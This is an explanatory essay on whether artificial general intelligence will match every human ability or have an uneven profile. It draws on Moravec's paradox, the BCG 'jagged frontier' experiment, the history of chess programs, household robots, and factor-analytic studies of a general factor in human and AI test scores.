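# Whether artificial general intelligence will have every human ability or an uneven set of its own

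## What it would mean for AI to have every human ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026).

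Definitions of AGI still differ on how broad its abilities must be and which humans it is compared with, so a model can meet one definition but not another. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a group that evaluates AI models, lists several. The common definition is AI that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. METR itself reserves the term for AI that could take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last months.

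None of these wordings requires every human ability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, has separate levels for agents that can handle most human cognitive domains and agents that can handle all of them. In much writing about the future, however, machines start out narrow, reach the human level and then pass it in practically everything. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model and find it in the books of Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom. The model may be right, but it is a claim about which abilities AI will have, and it does not follow from the definition of AGI.

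### The superset condition

A capability profile gives a system's level in each of a list of abilities, rather than one overall score. The human performance it is compared with is called the human baseline. An AI is a superset if it equals or exceeds the baseline in every human ability, whatever else it can do. If x₁ to xₙ are the AI's levels in n human abilities and b₁ to bₙ are the baseline levels, this means that xᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i.

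This is very different from having a high average. Take two imaginary systems and five abilities, with the human baseline at 100 for each:

| Ability | Human baseline | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 200 | 102 |
| Reading | 100 | 180 | 105 |
| Judging what another person feels | 100 | 120 | 103 |
| Making sense of a cluttered photograph | 100 | 110 | 101 |
| Remembering last week's instructions | 100 | 40 | 100 |
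| **Average** | 100 | 130 | 102 |

System A has a much higher average than System B, but only System B has every human ability, even though it barely outperforms people at anything. An employer using System A would have to repeat instructions every week, despite its skill at arithmetic.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, combined the two rules in one formula, the generalized mean, which raises each score to a power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores weigh more heavily, and in the limit of minus infinity only the lowest score counts. The superset condition requires this lowest score to reach the baseline. Fourati applied the formula to GPT-5, OpenAI's model of 2025, using scores in ten domains from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The ordinary average was 58%. Averaged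 over all values of p from −1 to 1, the score fell to 24%, largely because GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 is old now, but an ordinary average can hide a very low score in any model.

Requiring an AI to have every human ability also avoids a common objection to talk of "human-level" machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence has a great many dimensions and that any way of weighting them into one number is arbitrary. That seems right, and it is a reason to reject averages, but comparing abilities one by one requires no weights. Nor do many dimensions make it impossible for a machine to match humans on all of them. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, an essay in the newsletter AGI Friday, quotes a satirical paper that argues in the same style that no machine could be larger than a human, since "largeness" might mean height, weight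 or volume. Many machines are larger than people by all three measures.

Judging whether an AI has every human ability requires a list of those abilities, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to such definitions on the grounds that a test without physical tasks such as locomotion is not really general.

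### Other outcomes

Humans have more general ability than other animals but lack some of their specific abilities. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, points out that dogs smell odours that people cannot, and that no person can learn an animal "language". AI could similarly be well ahead of people overall and still lack a few human abilities. Yampolskiy nonetheless expects AGI to have every human ability, because the paper defines AGI as an agent that can learn anything learnable.

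Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, suggested the name "Jagged AGI" for something like this in April 2025. Willison (2025) quotes him describing systems that are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work, yet unreliable enough that it often takes a human expert to find where they fail. A more lopsided AI would be extremely strong in a few areas and have deep deficits elsewhere. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such AI "savant" systems, according to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. She also applies the term to chatbots, which are fairly broad, so her category differs from Mollick's only by degree, in the number and depth of the gaps.

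AI may also have abilities that no human has, whichever of the other outcomes occurs. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving with LiDAR (measuring distance with laser pulses), generating images directly, and taking in text directly, whereas a person has to see or touch the letters. Yampolskiy adds predicting someone's age, gender and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. A profile built from human tests does not include any of these. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that another intelligence might also organize its knowledge by different distinctions than humans do, which a list of abilities would probably miss altogether.

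### Which humans, and with which tools

Whether an AI has every human ability depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a system translates tolerably well among a hundred languages. It is far better than the median adult, who speaks one or two, but a professional interpreter may well beat it in their own pair of languages. If it is compared with the best person alive for each pair, it almost certainly loses somewhere. Matching humanity as a whole would also require it to handle languages that hardly anyone has written down.

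Researchers use different baselines. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult, and expressly not with the combined skills of all such adults. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then asking whether the AI beats the sample's median, or reaches its 99th percentile, in all ten of the cognitive faculties they identify. Beating the best score in the sample would be stricter still, though they warn that a maximum is hard to estimate reliably. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) questions the use of any human baseline, calling "human" an ill-defined comparator because people differ by culture, schooling and access to tools, and individually.

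Reaching the median in every ability at once is a demanding standard. By definition, only about half of all people reach the median in any one ability. If ten abilities were statistically independent, about one person in 1,024 would reach it in all ten. The true share is higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it cannot exceed a half. Most people would therefore fail a superset test against the median person, and everybody would fail one against the best performer in each ability. Saying that an AI has a superset of human abilities is thus a much stronger claim than saying it is "as capable as a human". A single AI might still meet this standard where no person could, because (as Yampolskiy notes) skills do not transfer easily between people, while one system can in principle hold them all.

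Whether an AI matches people also depends on which tools each may use. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone can do it with a calculator. Burnell and colleagues note that if an AI may search the web during a test of memory for historical events, the test measures searching. They would evaluate the whole system, including its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. They admit that this awkwardly makes the same model seem more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent when given a computer. At a minimum, they would give human participants the same tools as the AI.

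People are also better at some things than at others, so unevenness in AI has to mean something more than that. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) measures it against the typical human pattern. The paper converts each of a model's scores to a z-score, the distance from the human average in standard deviations of human scores, and calls a model jagged to the extent that its z-scores differ from one another. It also summarizes the spread in a single "jaggedness index". A model two standard deviations below the human average at everything would count as perfectly smooth. A model that was slightly better than people at reading, far better at arithmetic, and at least as good at everything else would be a superset of human ability but still jagged. Evidence that AI is becoming less uneven is therefore not automatically evidence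 that it is approaching a superset, or vice versa.

### The jagged frontier

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment on management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues worked with the Boston Consulting Group to see what happened when its staff used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They used a version from April 2023, so the results don't show what current models can do.

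The study had 758 consultants, who each did a first task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to continue without it, use GPT-4, or use GPT-4 after a short training in how to prompt it. About half of them were given up to 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Earlier tests had suggested that GPT-4 could do these tasks well. According to the journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that human graders rated about 32% higher.

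The other half had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 and also received the training. Graders who did not know the correct answer still found the AI-assisted recommendations, even the wrong ones, more coherent and persuasive.

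The researchers named the boundary between tasks AI can do well and tasks it can't the jagged technological frontier, because tasks that seem equally difficult to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it. The phrase later became famous, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiment included only one task outside the frontier, which its designers picked because GPT-4 would struggle with it. It also measured consultants working with AI, not AI alone, so some of the worse performance came from consultants trusting the model too much. The experiment does show that experienced people could not reliably tell where the model would fail, even on familiar work.

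### How language models learn

These systems are mostly large language models, neural networks that learn first from text and then from rewards. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes the text stage. A training program gives the network a passage with the last word missing. The network computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next word a little more probable. The program repeats this over a vast number of web pages, books and transcripts. GPT-3, a 2020 model, had about 175 billion weights. The network learns whatever helps it predict text, including rules of grammar and facts about chemistry, without anyone programming these in.

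To turn a network that continues text well into a useful assistant, developers train it further by reward. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes people provide the score by comparing several responses and choosing the best. The score can also come from an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a software test, and is then called a verifiable reward. Automatic checks let models practice on a vast scale, but only at tasks for which somebody has written a check. Morris and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may make models more jagged, though they did not test it.

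### The argument for an uneven AI

The case against expecting a superset has three premises:

1. People misjudge what makes a task hard.
2. There is no agreed account of what human intelligence consists of.
3. AI comes out of a different process from the one that produced human minds.

Yampolskiy observes that people call understanding speech or walking "easy" because these come naturally to them, and call playing Go or the violin "hard" because they take talent and effort. These labels are a poor guide to how hard a task is for a machine. If that is right, we can't safely assume that an AI that can do something hard can also do something easy. Burnell and colleagues concede that many debates about human cognition remain unsettled, and present their list of faculties as a starting point. An AI could therefore have every faculty on the best available list and still lack a human ability that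 nobody had thought to include.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy makes the argument from process most plainly in a short November 2025 essay, *The space of minds*. He writes that animals evolved in conditions where failing at any task could mean death, which pushed them toward general competence. Language models are shaped first by imitating human text, then by rewards on particular problems, and increasingly by users' approval. Failure doesn't threaten their survival in the same way, so an ability such as counting the letters in a word can stay weak as long as no training signal depends on it.

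Of these premises, only the difference in process gives a positive reason to expect gaps. Misjudged difficulty and a patchy theory of intelligence are facts about human ignorance, which undermines a confident forecast of permanent gaps as much as a confident forecast of none. Even the difference in process is not decisive, because a different process might reach every human ability by another route, and Karpathy grants that the models remain rooted in human writing. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its remaining deficits. AI would stay uneven only if there were some human abilities that neither developers nor the systems themselves ever trained for, and that training on other abilities did not also produce.

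## Chess, perception and early predictions of what machines would find hard

Since about 1950, AI researchers have published guesses about what would be hard for machines. These guesses, many of them about chess, form a long record for checking the premise that people misjudge difficulty. Strong chess players seemed to have high general intelligence. People who are good at one mental task also tend to be good at others (the general factor in human test scores), so it was natural to expect the same of machines.

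In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written an early chess program, suggested that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), a speech Simon gave in November 1957, made four predictions for the next ten years, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. A computer would be world chess champion, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. They expected to achieve this by working out how people solve loosely defined problems and programming computers to do the same.

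Douglas Hofstadter made nearly the opposite prediction in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought that any program that could beat anyone at chess would be a general intelligence, as temperamental as a person, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Both views assumed that a machine would end up with chess and the rest of human thought together, though Simon and Newell thought that chess would open the way to the rest and Hofstadter thought that the rest had to come first.

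### How Deep Blue won

The method that eventually won is older than either prediction. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from the fact that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. One move by each side therefore gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game about 10¹²⁰. A machine checking a million of these per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Shannon's answer was to look only a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions with a rough formula:

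score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, D, S and I for three kinds of badly placed pawns, and M for the available moves. The program assumes that Black always chooses the reply with the lowest score, so it picks the move for White whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's example White has three moves, which are worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best replies, so White plays the first.

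IBM's Deep Blue did essentially this, with a better formula and at great speed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reports that it had 256 special chess chips, examined 200 million positions a second and looked ahead 14 half-moves on average (a half-move is one player's turn). Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two positions a second. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, also attribute its success to a database of grandmaster games and a search that went deeper along some lines than others. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat Deep Blue in February 1996 with three wins, two draws and a loss. In May 1997 an improved version won the rematch by two games to one, with three draws.

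Deep Blue could do almost nothing except play chess. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the first match, points out that it could not learn, had no concept of a strategy or a fork, and could not determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could not even explain what checkmate was. The engineers, and the grandmasters who helped them tune the scoring formula, had some of the understanding it lacked, but the program itself had none of the general abilities that Hofstadter had thought necessary.

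After Deep Blue's first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter was already saying, "I used to think chess required thought." He said Deep Blue had shown that a player could bypass deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping wings, but he still believed that music and literature needed a soul. Shannon had foreseen this reaction in 1950, when he wrote that a good chess machine would force people either to accept mechanized thinking or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". Kasparov was more inclined to see the machine as thinking, and reported sensing an "alien intelligence" across the board.

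Davis partly defends Hofstadter. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it, which is the kind of abstraction Hofstadter had in mind. Kasparov lost the 1997 rematch, which weakened the example. Davis had allowed for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can abstract is far more adaptable than one who can't. This is true, but adaptability concerns how many things a mind can do, and Hofstadter's failed prediction was about chess.

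### Moravec's paradox

Seeing and moving turned out to be far harder for computers than expected, while chess was easier. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox.

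Moravec had worked out a reason a decade earlier, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978). He estimated that the human visual system processes ten images a second and applies about a thousand simple operations to each, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-pixel image. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI research at the time, took at least 160 seconds to do one of these operations, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced the gap to a factor of 100,000 to allow for shortcuts. Chess programs by then already played at a good amateur level.

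Moravec gives an evolutionary explanation for why seeing and moving feel easy even though they take so much computation. Animals have depended on both for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has improved the parts of the brain involved throughout that time. These parts work mostly without our awareness, so we don't notice how much they do. Nearly everyone is also extremely good at seeing and moving, so we have nobody to compare ourselves with. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It seems hard because we do it badly and with effort, but for the same reason a machine can match us at it while being only mediocre by some absolute standard. *Ripples and Puddles* compares calculation to making small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A person has to calm the whole pool first, but a machine can make the ripples in a shallow pan.

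*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) fills some gaps in this explanation. A skill's age can't be all that matters, since basic communication is also very old and computers communicate with each other much faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that getting better at the skill must have helped individuals survive or reproduce. Being a good communicator is of little use when the rest of your species is bad at it. Evolution also can't have encoded skills directly in the brain's connections, because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes by Erdil's count, while recording the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes. Evolution could instead improve the brain's general layout and its way of learning.

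Erdil also offers an explanation for why the paradox surprises people. We judge how hard a task is by how much better the best people are at it than the rest of us. Mathematicians differ enormously in their output, while adults differ little in their ability to pick up a cup, so we call mathematics hard and picking up a cup easy. But if natural selection has pushed everyone close to the limit on evolutionarily old skills, a small spread between people is a sign of difficulty. The resulting forecasting rule is that, at equal training time, AI should take over a task sooner if the gap between the median person and the best is wider.

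### Is the list of tasks selected?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of most AI forecasting, objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested the claim. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. In a hypothetical set of 400 tasks, with 100 in each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, difficulty for people is uncorrelated with difficulty for AI. If researchers leave out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the rest is −1.

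The forum post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* attributes much the same effect to memory, because people remember the cases that surprised them. It concludes that what humans find hard and what machines find hard are not well aligned, but that calling them opposites goes too far. One reply adds that human abilities cover a narrow range on any given scale. A person might handle three symbols easily and thirty only with great difficulty, while a computer that can manage three will soon manage thirty. On this view, a machine is nearly always either hopeless at a task or far better than people, and is comparable to them only briefly.

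These objections seem to refute the popular version of the paradox, that whatever is hard for us is easy for machines. They are much weaker against the narrower claim about formal reasoning and perception. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, Erdil notes, but could not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s, and selective memory can't explain a sixty-year gap.

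Narayanan also objects to the word "reasoning". The programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed domains, with fixed rules and complete information, and broke down outside them. Reasoning about law or medicine needs common sense, which Moravec himself had listed among the hard things in 1978. He even wrote in his book that reasoning works only because much older knowledge supports it. So there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that is easy to automate. Narayanan suspects that the difference comes from feedback. The result of a chess game can be checked at once, but nothing can grade a million legal arguments quickly and accurately. If so, the useful distinction is between tasks with and without an automatic check, and evolution has little to do with it. In a 1983 chapter quoted in the Wikipedia article *Moravec's paradox*, Newell had already called it a "myth" that higher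 reasoning is relatively easy to automate and recognition very difficult.

### "AI-complete" tasks

Researchers call a task AI-complete if solving it would require solving all the rest of AI too. Hofstadter in effect said this of chess, and others have said it of translation, computer vision and driving in traffic. Later progress has counted against these claims. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, thanks to neural networks that could only label photographs. Self-driving cars now carry passengers, and Narayanan calls them much safer than human drivers, yet they cannot do unrelated tasks such as discussing poetry.

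Mathematics competitions followed a similar course. Some forecasters had expected that doing well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, would take a general model stronger than any then available. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with systems specialized for proof and geometry. More general language models reached gold a year later. The forecasters were right that such models could do it, but they had wrongly expected narrower systems to fall well short. In a recent case, people lost their lead over AI on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

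Translation is a less clear case. Large language models now translate very well and can do many other things, which is roughly what someone who called translation AI-complete would have expected. But the label also implied that they would have every human ability, and they don't. The usual mistake was to assume that a machine must have the same abilities that people use to do a task.

### Robots at household tasks in 2026

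Moravec's paradox has held up longest in physical work, and robots are now beginning to test it in people's homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, June 2026) describes a demonstration in a model apartment in Wuhan. Asked aloud for breakfast, a wheeled robot called the SeeLight S1 fetched bread, microwaved fried chicken and had the meal ready within eight minutes. It also cleared the table and loaded a dishwasher. An expert quoted in the article thought the robots still needed to become more efficient and better at understanding different needs.

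That is impressive compared with the robots of a few years ago, though most people could microwave chicken faster. A model apartment is also much easier than a real one, because the company decides where everything goes and which tasks to show. Shen and Du reported that the first 100 robots had already entered household testing. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), published a day later, reported only that the maker had announced a free trial in 100 homes, to begin in the third quarter.

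By October a San Francisco company was betting that humanoid robots could clean customers' homes, Frandino (2026) reported for Reuters in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* Earlier attempts to automate this work had failed because homes are cluttered and unpredictable. The company's willingness to offer the service is a good sign, but it doesn't show how well the robots clean or how often a person has to step in. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) calls laundry the real test.

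Robots could sprint before they could fold shirts, which is surprising if Moravec's paradox is read simply as saying that everything physical is hard for machines. Running is at least as old as skilled use of the hands, and natural selection must have favoured it strongly. One plausible reason is that a robot can practise running in simulation, where falls do no damage and the distance covered can be measured exactly, while cloth is much harder to simulate.

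### Right order, wrong dates

Some forecasters did well at predicting which abilities would be hard to automate, and Moravec is the best example. His 1998 paper describes a "landscape of human competence" that computers flood from the bottom up. Arithmetic and rote memorization are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction the peaks. The lowlands and foothills did flood first. In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Mathematics and programming are now among AI's strongest subjects, and plumbers are still in demand.

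Moravec's dates were much worse. The 1978 essay suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected ten more years of faster computers to make possible robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. In 1998 Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, and that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s. The hardware arrived roughly on time. Erdil puts the brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second and a single H100, a common AI chip, in the same range. Human-level robots did not arrive with it, so computing power can't have been the only obstacle. By Erdil's reasoning, the brain must still have better algorithms for some of what it does.

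Even the predicted order has held only roughly. Moravec placed social interaction, along with hand-eye coordination, among the abilities machines would master last, yet chatbots could converse fluently well before any robot could reliably wash dishes. Someone who knew that formal reasoning would come before perception still could not have worked out from that where conversation, translation or running belonged in the order.

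Given this record, gaps may well turn up where nobody predicted them, but any particular gap won't necessarily last. Narayanan points out that vision used to be the standard example of a task machines couldn't do, and that most of the scientific ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough already existed when Moravec published *Mind Children*. Researchers had not yet run them on graphics chips. In 2010 a sceptic could have cited four decades of disappointing results as proof that machines would never recognize objects as well as people do, and would have been proved wrong within a few years.

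## The general factor in human test scores and its counterpart in AI

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Those with better verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better spatial skills, better memories and faster processing speed. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in test scores in 1904, and researchers have since found it in many cultures and with many kinds of test. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between two mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.5, one score accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other, so there are many exceptions.

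Psychologists largely agree that these correlations exist but disagree about what causes them. If one capacity produces all human mental abilities, a machine with enough of that capacity should have them all, but if the abilities depend on many separate mechanisms, a machine could have some and lack others.

### How factor analysis extracts g

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many tests. In the simplest version there is only one, the general factor or g, and a person's score on test i is

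scoreᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the person's level on the general factor, which is the same for every test, and eᵢ is whatever is specific to test i, including luck. Only the loading, λᵢ, is the same for everyone. If scores and g are measured in standard deviations, the loading is the correlation between the test and g. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings, so a computer searches for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that g explains, and the average of the squares gives the share g explains across the whole set of tests.

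Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Each test's loading on g is then √0.5, or about 0.71, and g explains 50% of the variance. Correlations vary in real data, and Ilić and Gignac give 40 to 50% as the usual figure for people. The rest of the variance comes from narrower abilities and measurement error, which is why someone with a high g can still be very bad at rotating shapes in their head.

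Many studies of AI use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of test scores with the largest variance. It does not separate out the variance unique to each test, so it gives higher figures, especially when there are few tests. If all correlations are 0.5, the first component explains 55% of the variance in ten tests and 60% in five. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component explains 40 to 60% of the variance in human test scores. It also cites evidence that g hardly depends on which tests psychologists choose, since the general factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

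### Broad and narrow abilities

Some clusters of tests correlate with each other more strongly than g alone would predict. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a widely used classification, arranges these clusters in two layers below g. The upper layer has about 16 broad abilities, and each of these contains narrow abilities that a few similar tests measure. For example, fluid reasoning is the broad ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and quantitative reasoning is a narrow ability within it. Ilić and Gignac name six other commonly studied broad abilities: comprehension-knowledge (such as vocabulary), short-term memory, visual processing, quantitative knowledge, processing speed, and reading and writing.

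The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model is the nearest thing psychology has to an agreed list of human mental abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten domains for scoring GPT-5 on it. As a checklist for AI, though, it has a serious gap, because it comes from factor analysis, which works on differences between people and can't detect an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree. For example, almost any adult knows that a cup still exists after somebody puts it in a cupboard. Scores on a test of this would hardly vary, so they could not correlate with anything. Moravec's paradox is about abilities like this.

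### What could cause the correlations

Spearman thought that a single capacity, a sort of "mental energy", contributed to performance on all the tests. Later researchers who also favour a single cause have suggested processing speed, neural efficiency, or a network linking the frontal and parietal parts of the brain.

Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that no such capacity is necessary. If each mind had 100 small, independent processes and each test drew on a random 50 of them, any two tests would share about 25 processes, so their scores would correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis would find a strong g in this population, even though nobody in it had a single general capacity. Kovacs and Conway proposed a similar but more specific idea, process overlap theory, in 2016. They argued that different tests need different processes, but many also need the same ones for controlling attention,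 so a weakness in those lowers many scores at once.

Mutualism, a 2006 theory by van der Maas and colleagues, traces the correlations to development. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Suppose two abilities start from independent potentials, k₁ and k₂, that vary equally between people, and each ability ends up higher by 27% of the other's level:

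x₁ = k₁ + 0.27x₂ and x₂ = k₂ + 0.27x₁

The adult abilities x₁ and x₂ then correlate at 2(0.27)/(1 + 0.27²), which is again about 0.5.

Howard Gardner argued in 1983 that people have several separate intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones, and that a single factor obscures them. On this view, standard tests correlate partly because most of them rely on the same skills with language and logic. Scores for fully independent intelligences should not correlate positively, so the correlations are evidence against Gardner for the abilities that standard tests cover. They are much weaker evidence about musical or interpersonal abilities, which standard tests rarely measure.

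The three worked cases (one capacity, Thomson's processes and mutualism) all give a correlation of 0.5. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it returns the same g for each. Krakauer therefore separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. According to Thomson's theory, process overlap and mutualism, the regularity exists but the capacity does not. To choose between these explanations, researchers need other evidence, such as whether a child's gains in one ability are followed by gains in others.

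Researchers have no agreed account of what causes human intelligence, though they agree more on which abilities it includes. The theories also lead to different expectations for AI. If Spearman was right, improving an AI's underlying capacity should improve all its abilities. If mutualism is right, human abilities are correlated because of how children develop. Language models don't develop that way, so their abilities may not be correlated.

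### The same statistics applied to AI models

Researchers can run a factor analysis on AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) as a test. Early results conflicted. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor. The *ADELE technical blog* presents this conflict as a sign that the tests covered too narrow a range, and adds that AI may need a different range from people.

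Ilić and Gignac had by far the larger sample. In the journal version of their study, they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 models on a public leaderboard, which left 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from CHC theory. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, well above the human figure. The models had a stronger g than people do, but the structure beneath it was different. The four broad abilities did not appear as separate factors, and the only group that did appear mixed knowledge with reading.

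Newer studies mostly agree that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found it in widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) found it in tests of creativity, where it remained after the researchers statistically controlled for fluid reasoning. Krakauer applied principal component analysis to models released up to 2025.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the main factor |
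|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that its main factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but keeps three factors to predict scores. The lowest figure, about half the variance, is for the first component in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. That analysis covers a wider mix of benchmarks, including computer use and video, but Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores.

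These percentages are hard to compare with the human ones because part of the AI factor is progress over time. A model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 on practically everything, so a sample that includes both will show high correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives this warning about its own median correlation of 0.73. Krakauer removed the trend by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing what was left. The main component's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still large.

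Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for size, and that a statistical model accounting for size separately fits better and no longer has this factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with general ability, so size explained about 29% of the variance. Training must account for much of the rest. Longer tests also give more reliable scores and higher correlations, and AI tests can have thousands of questions because a model doesn't get tired. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, which probably raised the correlations too.

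Krakauer thinks the general factor is now weakening as developers specialize. On four benchmarks, the main component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group has just four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor. Benchmark scores also correlate negatively, at −0.24 on average, once the main component is removed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. When five tests have nearly equal weights in a component, removing it forces each model's remaining scores to sum to about zero, so their average correlation must be around −1/4 whether or not anyone is specializing. It is more informative that some pairs still correlated positively, namely competition mathematics with hard science questions and school arithmetic with programming.

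Epoch AI's second component also suggests some specialization, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the component's name, "Claudiness".

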